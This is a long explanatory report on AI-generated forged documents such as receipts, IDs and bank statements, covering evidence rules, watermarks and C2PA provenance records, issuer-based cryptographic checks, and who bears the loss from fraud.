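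The proposal matters because a party may try to prove forgery with a detector. Suppose the hotel's lawyer uploads the delivery receipt to a website, which rates it 94% likely to be AI-made. If the lawyer offered that score at trial without an expert, Rule 707 would presumably apply, and the hotel would have to show, among other things, that the detector works reliably on material like this receipt. Few published tests would help, since detectors that do well on familiar fakes often fail on new image models or recompressed files.

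More than 70 people and organisations sent written comments on Rule 707, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no current problem, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI and to require advance notice and, ordinarily, an expert, but it did not send the new version out for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that oversees it declined to act in June and returned the rule for further study.

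States have not filled the gap together. Bellin reports that they have been unable to reach consensus on a solution.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

As people learn what image models can do, it becomes easier to dismiss a genuine but damaging document as AI-made. Lawyers call the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". The other side may need an expert to answer even a one-sentence accusation.

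Courts have mostly refused to act on a bare accusation that evidence is fake. The Iowa Supreme Court held that suggesting a video could be a deepfake is not enough to keep it out of evidence, according to Internet Cases (2026). Furman's report cites two older federal cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a ruling that a defendant could not show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court reversed the judgment for the defendant.

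Judges have not been consistent, however. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal describes a trial in which the defence asked a government agent whether a video might have been manipulated with AI. The judge allowed the questions even though the defence lawyer, when asked, could not support the theory. The journal notes that professional rules already restrict lawyers from raising issues without a basis. Those rules do not bind people who represent themselves.

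Draft Rule 901(c) would help here because its first step requires evidence before the court opens an inquiry, but a juror could still privately doubt every screenshot.

### Canada's reliance on guidance

Canadian courts face the same two dangers and have so far relied mainly on advice to judges. The Canadian Judicial Council released guidelines on AI and digital evidence in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidelines are not binding and create no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges are to use familiar tools: authentication, reliability, the weight the evidence deserves, the record of who held it, and cross-examination.

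Under the guidelines, a judge should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand, but should decide it based on the rest of the evidence. The Council's example is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

The American draft would set a fixed threshold and, once it is met, shift the burden to the other side. The Canadian approach leaves more to the judge. That may help a party who can't afford an expert, because they can point to other evidence that supports or contradicts the document, but it makes rulings harder to predict. Ontario may soon move closer to the American approach of written rules. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a committee was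 drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November.

### Who pays, and parties without lawyers

In the US, each side ordinarily pays for its own expert. Suppose a tenant sues for a $1,500 deposit and offers a receipt that the landlord says is AI-made. If an expert charges $3,000, it makes no sense for either side to hire one. Under a rule like 901(c), the landlord would need some evidence to begin the challenge, so a bare accusation would not be enough. But if the landlord had enough evidence, the tenant would have to prove the receipt authentic or the court would exclude it. A property company that handles many such disputes could spread the cost of an expert over all of them, but the tenant could not.

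Small claims courts often relax the formal rules of evidence, and the judge usually decides the facts. Stricter admission rules would therefore change little there, because the judge has to look at a receipt anyway. Tan and colleagues suggest that legal proceedings should treat visual evidence as "inherently contestable" and check it with a combination of trained reviewers, language models and provenance records. These checks would catch more fakes than waiting for someone to object, but they could cost more than a small claim is worth.

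Family courts often have to act quickly on private events that nobody else saw. At a conference session covered by the ABA Journal, a speaker named Embry imagined a husband in a domestic assault case who produces a recording of his wife threatening him. Embry thought a judge would at first consider it "probably valid". A screenshot of threatening messages raises the same difficulty, though the other person's phone or the messaging company may hold a copy.

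US immigration courts are not bound by the federal evidence rules, and an asylum seeker may need to prove a birth, a marriage or an arrest with papers from the government they fled. Asking that government to confirm the papers could put relatives in danger. An official who has rarely seen such certificates may mistake cheap printing for forgery, as participants in the Montréal experiment did with real receipts. An accusation of AI forgery would therefore be especially hard to answer in immigration court, whether or not it was true.

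Signed records of how a file was made could eventually reduce the cost of some of these disputes, but Wu and colleagues point out that they would not settle whether the event the file documents took place. Any judge with enough time can already use a cheaper method and make the parties explain their exhibits, as Kolakowski did.

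## Watermarks and provenance records

OpenAI and Google now mark the images their models generate so that software can identify them later without analysing their appearance. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image itself. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file, stating what made or changed the image. OpenAI uses both because a provenance record carries more information and a watermark survives more handling.

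### How a watermark works

Google's SynthID adds its watermark after the image model has generated the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google trained for this. The encoder changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people should not notice. The decoder scores how strongly a picture seems to contain the pattern. Google also trained the decoder on altered copies, so that it can find the pattern after ordinary changes such as compression or cropping.

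The encoder works on the finished picture, so it presumably marks the whole image even when the user asked for one small change. A watermark could therefore expose an edit to a single digit, which most detectors struggle to find.

To decide whether a score is high enough, Google compares it with the scores of unmarked pictures. If *k* out of *n* unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, then

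$$p = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}$$

estimates how often an unmarked picture would score that high by chance. With 9,999 unmarked pictures, 4 of which score at least as high, *p* is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A checker willing to accept false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures would report a watermark. A checker that allowed only 0.01% would not, and it would also miss more genuine marks that compression had weakened. The software can also decline to answer when a score is borderline.

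Gowal and colleagues at Google tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for the company's partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. With the false alarm rate set at 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks. It still found 98.06% after the most severe combinations of changes, compared with 56% for the best rival.

However, those were photographs of ordinary scenes. The paper says that images with few colours or large uniform areas are harder to mark invisibly, and a developer may choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A bank statement is mostly white, so it may be one of the harder cases, but the paper gives no separate figure for documents.

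A watermark can also carry a short message, such as a code identifying the model that made the picture. SynthID-O can hold 136 bits. OpenAI says its watermarks contain nothing about the user or the prompt, so an employer who finds one on a receipt cannot learn from it who made the picture.

### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records is Content Credentials, published by an industry coalition called C2PA. An image app that follows the standard first calculates a hash of the finished picture, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. It then writes a statement called a manifest, which includes the hash and can record that an AI tool made the picture and when. The app adds a digital signature made with its developer's secret key, along with a certificate that identifies the signer. It stores all of this in the file as metadata.

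Software that reads the record recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature and whether the signer is trusted. If these checks pass, the reader knows who signed the statement and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the C2PA standard lets a signer exclude part of a file from the hash, and that a reader may not notice changes there. It also stresses that C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity". A camera's signed record can correctly state that the camera took a photograph, even if the photograph shows a forged receipt. Similarly, a bank can't use an image app's signature to verify the balance on a statement, but it could use a signature from the bank that issued the statement.

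A provenance record also has to stay with the file to be useful. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove the record.

### One fake receipt on its way to an expense portal

Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT for a picture of a restaurant receipt and downloads the file. The file should contain both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. If the employee uploads it directly to the expense portal, software could read either one.

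Instead, the employee takes a screenshot. The phone creates a new file from what is on the screen, without the C2PA record. The watermark is in the pixels, so it will probably survive. OpenAI says it designed the watermark to withstand changes that can include screenshots, but warns that a screenshot may make it harder to detect.

*CLaW* (2026) reports a test of a different watermark, a research system that recovered 99.04% of the hidden bits from desktop screenshots and 84.21% from phone photographs of a screen, with 100 images in each test. Guessing would get half the bits right. In a 100-bit message, 84 correct bits would still be far more than chance would produce, so software could detect the mark despite misreading part of the message. The phone-photo result matters for identity checks that require live capture, because a forger may hold a screen up to the camera.

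The employee then sends the screenshot through a messaging service, which compresses it and may shrink it. The C2PA record is already gone, and this processing weakens the watermark a little. OpenAI doesn't say how often the watermark survives particular messaging apps.

There is better evidence for X, formerly Twitter. In *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild*, Zewde, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected pictures posted there in the six days after OpenAI released GPT-Image-2 on 21 April 2026. From 27,662 records, they confirmed 10,217 pictures as generated by the model, based on the wording of the post or X's "Made with AI" badge.

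X had removed all embedded metadata from these pictures, including any C2PA record. It had apparently also resized about three-quarters of them, since only 2,484 still had one of the model's standard sizes. Several of the researchers work for Scam AI, which benefits if provenance records fail, but a separate test of 200 pictures from X also found no C2PA records.

X's badge partly replaces the lost record. Zewde and colleagues checked posts that mentioned GPT-Image-2 without clearly saying that it had made the picture, and 53.7% of those that loaded had the badge. The researchers did not treat a missing badge as evidence that a picture was not made by AI, because users can opt out and X may add the badge later. The badge is part of the web page, so it does not stay with a picture that someone saves and submits elsewhere.

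Finally, the employee uploads the screenshot to the expense portal. Software that reads metadata finds no trace of ChatGPT. The watermark may still be there, but the portal can detect it only by running OpenAI's checker.

### Testing OpenAI's watermark on real posts

The separate test of pictures from X also measured how often OpenAI's checker found the company's watermark. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, submitted 200 GPT-Image-2 pictures and 200 photographs taken before such models existed. The checker found the watermark in 36 of the 200 AI pictures and in none of the photographs.

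Only 18% of the pictures had the watermark, but OpenAI was still introducing it. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April had it. Of the 55 posted from that date on, 36 (65%) did.

The 65% does not measure how often marks survive, because some people may have posted pictures they made before OpenAI started marking them, and some pictures may have come from another model. X's processing may also have destroyed some marks. Ali's data cannot separate these explanations, so the data do not contradict Google's 99.98%, but they do show that a checker can miss many AI pictures in ordinary use. Repeating the analysis with pictures from later in the year would be more informative.

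There were no false alarms in 200 genuine photographs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

### False alarms on documents

Some watermark detectors raise far more false alarms than their developers intended. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) found that the built-in detector of TrustMark, an openly available watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. They recommend checking for the expected message instead of accepting any message the detector can decode.

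The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of picture. A secret key determines each watermark's hidden pattern. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random keys for each of three image watermarks in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. They set the cut-offs on ordinary photographs to allow 1% false alarms, and counted a key as bad if its actual rate was above 1.5%. Almost no keys were bad on other ordinary photographs. The table gives the worst result across all the kinds of image they tried, including chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages.

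| Watermark | Bad keys, cut-off set on photographs | Bad keys, much stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 40.1% | 0% |
| Stable Signature | 26.4% | 0% |
| VideoSeal | 11.7% | 0% |

Some keys happen to match features that many unmarked images share. A developer normally uses one key for everything, so choosing one of these keys affects every check. The stricter cut-off required a *p* of 0.0025% or less, and the detectors still found at least 99.9% of the marks in these tests.

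Dao and colleagues did not test SynthID's image watermark, but Google's paper describes setting cut-offs from a sample of unmarked pictures. That approach failed in Dao and colleagues' tests when the kind of picture changed. A bank statement viewed in an app looks more like a web page than like a holiday photograph. A bank should have a false-alarm rate measured on thousands of genuine statements before it acts on a watermark alone.

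### Recovering a lost record

C2PA has a way to recover a record that a file has lost. The image app's developer can keep a copy of the record in a database. Software then searches for the copy using either a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the picture's appearance, or a watermark that contains the record's address.

In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the best fingerprint method recognised 75.5% of altered pictures, with one false match per 10 million comparisons. At that rate, comparing one receipt with one week of OpenAI's images (4 billion) would produce about 400 false matches on average. Receipts would probably do worse than most pictures, because near-copies caused most of the false matches in the tests and receipts from the same restaurant chain look almost alike. Each false match would attach another picture's history to an honest employee's receipt.

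### What a found mark and a missing mark show

A mark found by a well-tested checker is strong evidence that an AI tool processed the picture, but a missing mark shows very little. Pictures may have no mark if they were made with an open-weight model on the user's own computer, with a template, or by hand editing. VerifTools generated 915,655 documents, apparently without AI, so an AI watermark would not have exposed any of them.

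People can also remove marks deliberately, and Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security against attacks is impossible. Forgers can counterfeit marks too. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes the danger of forgers imitating a watermark, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that they can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture.

Suppose employees submit 10,000 receipts, 100 of them fake. Half of the fakes come from an app that watermarks its images, and the watermark is still readable on 80% of those. A watermark detector will flag those 40 fakes. If its false alarm rate is 0.1%, it will also flag about 10 of the 9,900 genuine receipts, so four in five flagged receipts will be fake. The other 9,950 receipts will still include 60 fakes, or 0.6%, compared with 1% before the check, so a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a receipt is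 genuine.

An employer could treat a missing provenance record as suspicious only if genuine receipts normally had one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes this argument about online media in general. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA records in 2023, but restaurant tills do not sign the receipts they print, and most employees photograph receipts with whatever phone they have.

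A genuine AI mark does not prove fraud, either. OpenAI says its signals do not show whether its tools generated a picture or only edited one, or how much they changed. A tenant might use ChatGPT to make a faded scan readable, and an employee might use it to straighten a crooked photo of a real receipt. If 1% of the honest employees in the example did this, and 80% of those marks survived, the checker would find about 79 more marked receipts for real purchases. Fewer than a third of its reports would then involve a fake, even though nearly all the marks would be genuine.

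An employer who finds a watermark on a receipt should ask for the original photograph or check the card payment before accusing anyone. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) similarly argues that an internal flag and a legal accusation need different standards of evidence. Even an honest restoration should be checked, because a model that redraws a blurred receipt may guess some digits wrong.

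Watermarks and provenance records could help much more with receipts than with identity documents. Most of the fake receipts AppZen catches are AI-made, and many of these probably come from ordinary chatbots. Sumsub reports that 2% of the fake IDs it catches are AI-made. If that is roughly right, even a tool that detected every watermark and provenance record would miss nearly all the fake IDs Sumsub catches.

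### Which developers mark pictures, and who reads the marks

Google announced its SynthID watermark in August 2023 and had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. At that time, only trusted testers could use the SynthID checking service. In November 2025, Google added a check for the watermark to its Gemini app.

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company was adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. The company also introduced a public checker, which now accepts images, audio and PDFs. If the checker finds nothing, it does not report that the picture is free of AI.

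OpenAI's coverage excludes some older models that it plans to withdraw from its developer interface, including GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5, which made fakes for two of the experiments with reviewers. Coverage also varies for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. PDFs exported from supported OpenAI tools carry a C2PA record but no watermark, so converting one to an image removes the only mark. OpenAI's checker is not designed to recognise images from other developers' models, so an expense platform that wanted wide coverage would need several checkers.

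Accounting Today's *Ramp releases tool to detect AI-generated receipts* describes how Ramp, an expense-management company, built a tool within 24 hours to flag files whose metadata contains markers of AI generators. Dave Wieseneck of Ramp compared the tool to locking a front door because it deters casual fraudsters but not professionals.

Many people who fake small receipts may not know that the file records which tool they used, so checking for that record can still catch some of them. But according to The Decoder, SAP Concur has warned that people can get around the check by taking a screenshot.

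Expense companies' public descriptions of their checks mention metadata much more than watermarks, and it is unclear whether any bank or insurer routinely looks for either. OpenAI's terms may partly explain this. Since July 2026, companies have been able to build OpenAI's checker into their own software for free, up to a usage limit. OpenAI offers higher limits for work such as journalism, research and regulation, but currently not for commercial fraud prevention. A small employer could check a few suspicious receipts this way, but a large expense platform probably could not check every claim. The platform would also have to send employees' receipts to OpenAI, which says it does not store them unless the law requires it.

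### Labelling laws

The European Union, California and China all now have laws on marking AI-made pictures. Their main duties fall on developers, and the dates differ.

| Law | What developers of image models must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Mark AI-generated or manipulated output in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
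| California's AI Transparency Act | Put a hidden disclosure in generated pictures, offer users a visible one, and provide a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| China's 2025 labelling measures | Add a label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label | 1 September 2025 |

The EU's four-month grace period for older systems has just ended. It comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Only systems placed on the market before 2 August qualified, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the delay did not apply to the AI Act's other transparency duties, such as those for people who use AI to make deepfakes.

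Article 50(2) does not require a particular technique or set a minimum success rate. It also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. A sharpened scan may therefore carry no mark, but changing the total on an invoice should not qualify for the exemption.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers more detailed guidance on how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. OpenAI has signed it.

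California's law covers developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment postponed it to August. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also bars large social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, as far as this is technically feasible. Makers of cameras and phones must offer a provenance option on new devices from 2028.

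China's measures also require platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata label and tell viewers when they find one. A user can ask a developer for a picture without the visible label, but the developer must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The measures forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously.

If the employee sent the original file of the fake receipt through a messaging service that counts as a large platform, California's platform rule would require the service to preserve the file's C2PA record where feasible, and the expense portal could then read it. The rule would make no difference to the screenshot, which had no C2PA record when the employee sent it.

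## Checks that confirm a document with its issuer

An issuer check confirms a document with the body that issued it, through a chip, a digital signature, a database or a direct data link. An image model can copy the look of a bank statement, but it cannot change the bank's records. A forger needs the issuer's secret key to pass a signature check and a matching record to pass a database check, and a more realistic image provides neither.

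### How a bank reads a passport chip

When a bank's app asks a new customer to hold their passport against the phone, the phone must first unlock the chip. This step prevents strangers from reading the chip through a bag. In an older unlocking method, the phone builds a password from the passport number, birth date and expiry date on the photo page. ICAO's *Doc 9303 Cryptographic Key Length Review* (2024), guidance from the UN agency that sets passport standards, gives 73 random bits as the upper limit on how hard this password is to guess. It is usually easier, because many passport numbers are not random. This weakens privacy, but someone who unlocks the chip still cannot alter its data unnoticed.

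The chip stores the holder's details and portrait, along with a list of their hashes that the issuing country has signed with a secret key. The app recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. If a forger replaces the portrait, its hash no longer matches the one in the list, and if the forger also rewrites the list, the signature no longer verifies.

A forger could still sign the new list with their own key and label that key "France". The app therefore also needs a certificate for the signing key, signed by the country's top-level key, and an authentic copy of the country's own certificate. No single top-level key covers all countries. Each country runs its own system and exchanges certificates with the others, partly through a directory that ICAO supports.

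Every chip passport must carry such a signature, but the signature stays valid if someone clones the chip by copying its data onto a blank one. Some chips therefore also contain a secret key that a reader cannot extract. In one version of the test, the app sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the app checks the result against a public key in the signed data. A clone fails because it lacks the secret key. ICAO lets each country decide whether to include this protection, so a bank cannot rely on it for every passport.

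Finally, the app compares the chip's data with the printed page, and the chip's portrait with the selfie. The issuing country has digitally signed that portrait, so a forger cannot replace it with their own to pass the face match.

A failed chip reading does not prove that a passport is forged. ICAO wants border systems to show a separate result for a passport that does not respond, because some chips break and some passports never had one. A border guard can then look for the chip symbol on the cover and examine the document by hand. If a bank accepts a photograph when the chip can't be read, forgers have a reason to say that their chip is broken.

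Das and colleagues consider chips unsuitable for many remote checks because they need special readers. Many recent phones can read a passport chip, but not every customer has such a phone. Das and colleagues also warn that a criminal can relay messages between the checker and a genuine chip somewhere else. The criminal would still need access to a real passport and a way past the face match.

### Mobile driving licences and wallets

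A mobile driving licence is signed data on a phone. The motor vehicle department signs a list with a separate hash for each item, such as the name or birth date. When a bank asks for the name and birth date and the customer agrees, the phone sends only those two items and the signed list. It also uses its own secret key to show that the licence is not a copy. The app may display a picture of a card, but a screenshot of that picture contains neither the signed data nor the proof made with the phone's key.

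A digital identity wallet is an app that can hold several credentials digitally signed by their issuers. If universities routinely signed diplomas in the same way, a medical association could reject a chatbot-made diploma without calling the university.

Mobile licences are only as reliable as the process used to issue them. Under a NIST profile for issuing them, the issuer compares the applicant's evidence with its own records and confirms that the applicant still has a valid licence or state ID. Checking the physical card's security features is optional. The issuer knows which cards it issued, so it depends much less on the card's appearance than a bank does.

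### Signed PDFs and barcodes

A bank can also digitally sign a PDF statement, and changing even one digit then makes the signature invalid. Signatures would have exposed all 134 edited PDFs in the loan processor experiment if the issuers had signed the originals and the reviewers had refused any file without a valid signature. The lender also has to check who signed, because a forger can sign a false statement with their own certificate. Printing the file or taking a screenshot removes the signature, as it does a C2PA record.

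A signed barcode can still be verified after it is printed. ICAO's standards include "visible digital seals", which are barcodes that contain both data and the issuer's signature. A careful forger can generate an ordinary barcode that matches the printed details, but can only copy a signed one from a genuine document. A scan of the copy will show the original holder's details, and the checker has to compare these with the printed details to detect the forgery.

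Copying would be a bigger problem for receipts. A signed barcode could confirm a restaurant's name, the date and the total, but two employees could still submit the same genuine receipt. Their employer would need a record of the receipts it had already reimbursed.

### Looking up a government record

A database lookup works even when the document has no chip or signature. Temoshok and colleagues name the Social Security Administration as a source for confirming Social Security numbers. The motor vehicle administrators' association runs a service that gives checkers access to state licence data.

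Checking an applicant's details against the issuer's records catches invented people but not thieves whose stolen details match. A badly designed check can also help a thief correct details that don't match. For example, if a thief has someone's name and licence number and the bank's form reports that only the birth date is wrong, the thief can keep trying dates. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require operators to prevent failed applicants from working out which details were right. They also require a check of death records, which can catch people using a dead person's identity.

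### A forged statement against a bank-data link

Even flawlessly edited bank statements would not help the earlier loan applicant, who took home $5,000 a month but claimed $7,000, if the lender got the transactions from the bank instead. The lender sends the applicant to the bank's own login page, where the applicant approves access to the account. The bank then sends three months of transactions directly to the lender, or to a data company working for it, and they show three deposits of $5,000. The applicant never handles the data, so they have no chance to replace it with the edited statements.

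The applicant could log in to a richer person's account, but would need that person's password and any second login code. The account would also be in that person's name, so the applicant would have to impersonate them when applying for the loan.

Alternatively, the applicant could move real money. If a friend sends $2,000 each month and gets it back before the next payday, the same $2,000 is enough for all three months. The bank's data would be accurate, and the lender could still overestimate the applicant's income. But the data would also show the repayments and the friend's name. To avoid showing repayments, the applicant would have to leave the money in the account, which would take $6,000. Disguising the payments as salary would require help from someone in the employer's payroll office.

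An applicant could also get an employee at the bank or the data company to change the data itself. All these methods take more effort than editing a PDF, and most leave evidence in records that the applicant does not control. The link covers only the accounts that the applicant chooses to connect, so it may not reveal debts elsewhere.

The easiest way for a forger to respond is to avoid the link by saying that their bank does not support it and offering to upload statements instead. If 20 of 1,000 applicants have forged statements and 800 of the honest ones use the link, all the forgeries will be among the other 200 applications, where they make up 10% instead of 2%. With fewer uploads to check, the lender can examine each one more carefully, but nine in ten of the people it examines will be honest.

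Payment data can expose a false receipt in the same way. If an employee pays with a company card, the employer's card records show the merchant, the date and the amount. A receipt for a meal that nobody bought will not match any payment. The records do not show who ate the meal, so they cannot expose a family dinner claimed as a client lunch. They also omit purchases made with cash or the employee's own card. An employer could ask to see the employee's private account, but that would be very intrusive as a way to check a receipt for a $32 lunch.

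### Adoption without fraud figures

The current US Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (NIST, 2025), allow cryptographic checks but do not require them. The part by Temoshok and colleagues lists cryptographic verification as one acceptable way to validate a document, alongside automated document checks and visual inspection by trained staff. An organisation can therefore follow the guidelines and still judge a document from a picture, as long as it also checks the personal details with a suitable source.

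In March 2026, NIST published a first draft of *Digital Identities—Mobile Driver's License (mDL)* (Choong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a guide intended to speed up adoption by financial institutions. The password-manager company 1Password describes the draft as a move from uploaded documents to signed data, according to a summary by NHI Mgmt Group. In September, Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, added mobile driver's licences, according to *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026). *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Congress and the Treasury are also promoting cryptographic identity, partly because of AI fraud and mass breaches of identity data.

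A 2024 EU regulation gave each member state until about the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet. That deadline is too recent for the wallets to have measurably affected fraud across the EU.

More than a billion people in India have an Aadhaar number, and the card carries a QR code with details signed by the issuing authority. A chatbot's Aadhaar card with Elon Musk's face should fail when someone scans the code with software that checks the signature, but a lender that looks only at the picture isn't protected. Das and colleagues cite a 2025 Forrester–Experian survey for India in which 69% of organisations considered their KYC systems inadequate against AI-generated IDs. The survey measures opinion, and Experian sells identity checks, but the result suggests that issuing signed cards has not solved the problem for the organisations that receive them.

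No one seems to have published a measurement of how much document fraud fell after a bank, lender or government replaced pictures with any of these checks. There are strong technical reasons to expect the checks to stop forged pictures, but total fraud could fall much less than forgery does if criminals move to another bank or method. A convincing study would have to count account takeovers and loans in stolen names as well as forged documents.

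### Exclusion and privacy

Issuer checks work best for people who already have good documents, a recent phone and a bank account. A newly arrived migrant may have none of these. An older customer may have a passport with a chip but no phone that can read it. Temoshok and colleagues require identity-checking services to have a policy for applicants who lack enough evidence, and a way to appeal a failed fraud check. They also recommend offering help from a trained person, called a trusted referee, to people who fail automated remote fraud checks. Providing this help may be the most expensive part of the system for a bank that is closing branches to save money.

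Small businesses create a similar gap. A café with a basic till can't digitally sign its receipts and has no service that an employer can use to check them. If employers accepted only receipts they could confirm electronically, staff might have to avoid such cafés or pay for their own lunch.

The checks can also reveal more than the document did. A single bank statement shows a landlord a month of a tenant's spending, but a data link may show a year of it, including payments to doctors, political groups or a trade union. Mobile licences can limit what is shared, since a shop can ask for proof that a customer is over 21 without seeing their address. But a company can still ask for every item on the licence and turn away customers who refuse.

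Live lookups create another privacy risk. When a company queries a government database, the government can learn which company a person is dealing with, and when. A company that already has the issuer's certificate can check a signature without contacting the issuer. A bank can therefore confirm a refugee's chip passport without alerting the government the refugee fled.

### Fraud with genuine credentials

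Criminals who cannot forge a signature can try to steal or fraudulently obtain a document that already has one. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) describes research by Socure in which offenders used genuine identities to get past traditional checks. Socure has a commercial interest because it sells identity checks, but its finding is consistent with the injection attacks Entrust reported, many of which used real people's documents.

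The application process then becomes a more attractive target. The suspect in Murcia who altered his face on camera was trying to get electronic signature certificates, which could have let him sign in other people's names. Someone can also apply for a real passport with a morphed photograph. The country will then sign a portrait that two people can use, and the chip will pass every cryptographic test.

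A bribed clerk can approve a false application, giving the applicant a genuine document and a matching database record without the use of an image model. Temoshok and colleagues require identity-checking services to have controls against collusion by staff who can influence decisions. Das and colleagues call compromise at the point of issue rare but potentially systemic.

A criminal who steals a country's signing key could make any data on a passport chip appear authentic, while one who steals the secret key from a single chip can clone only documents that use that key. ICAO therefore advises countries to strengthen their signing systems before they strengthen the keys on individual chips.

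### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

A criminal who could calculate a signing key, or forge signatures without it, would not need to steal it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to do either against 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used signature method. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. That September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a technique that was practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

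Passports can use RSA or a method based on elliptic curves. ICAO's 2024 guidance rates each key by its strength in bits, where *n* bits means an attacker needs about 2ⁿ operations to break it.

| Signing key | Strength in bits | ICAO's advice for new documents |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 1,024 bits | At most 80 | Not recommended |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | At most 112 | Acceptable |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | At most 128 | Recommended |
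| Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 128 | Recommended |

By these ratings, which predate the 2026 findings, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 4.3 billion (2³²) times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key. The November findings therefore affect document signatures only where an issuer has used very short keys. Documents signed with such keys may still be in circulation, because ICAO's advice covers only new documents and countries must still support the older permitted keys when they check passports.

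The December announcement does not establish whether any document-signing key is at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithm and did not mention passports, licences or signed documents. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to such methods faster, although officials saw no immediate threat.

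Identity documents will be slow to follow. ICAO's *Quantum Safe Mechanisms for the Document Issuing PKI and Passive Authentication* (2025), written for a November meeting, was still proposing to start work on a technical specification for passports. It warned that someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate a country's signing key and issue false passports that would appear cryptographically genuine. In the US, the Government Accountability Office found 24 major agencies unprepared for quantum threats, which raised concerns about digital credentials (Kimery, *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*, 2026). Passports can be valid for ten years, so one issued with today's signatures in December 2026 could still be in use in 2036.

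## Who should bear responsibility for detection

When a bank opens an account for someone with a forged licence, the person who loses money is often a stranger whom the forger tricks into sending money to that account. UK law makes the banks share most of that loss, while US law usually leaves it with the victim. Neither country's rules on scam payments assign any of the loss to the developer of the image model, the issuer of the genuine document or the vendor that checked the picture.

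### What the law asks of banks

US regulations do not require a bank to detect every forgery. According to eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank's procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer is. The bank must collect a name, birth date, address and identification number before it opens the account, but it can verify them within a reasonable time afterwards, using documents, other sources such as a credit bureau, or both. If it cannot form a reasonable belief, its procedures should set out when to refuse or close the account and when to report the customer.

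The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, says a bank need not establish the accuracy of every detail. A bank with sensible procedures can therefore accept an excellent forgery without breaking the rule. But FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification* tells banks to add checks that suit their risks, including those created by how they open accounts. The more banks learn about forged pictures, the harder it becomes to argue that a belief about a customer's identity is reasonable when it rests on a picture alone.

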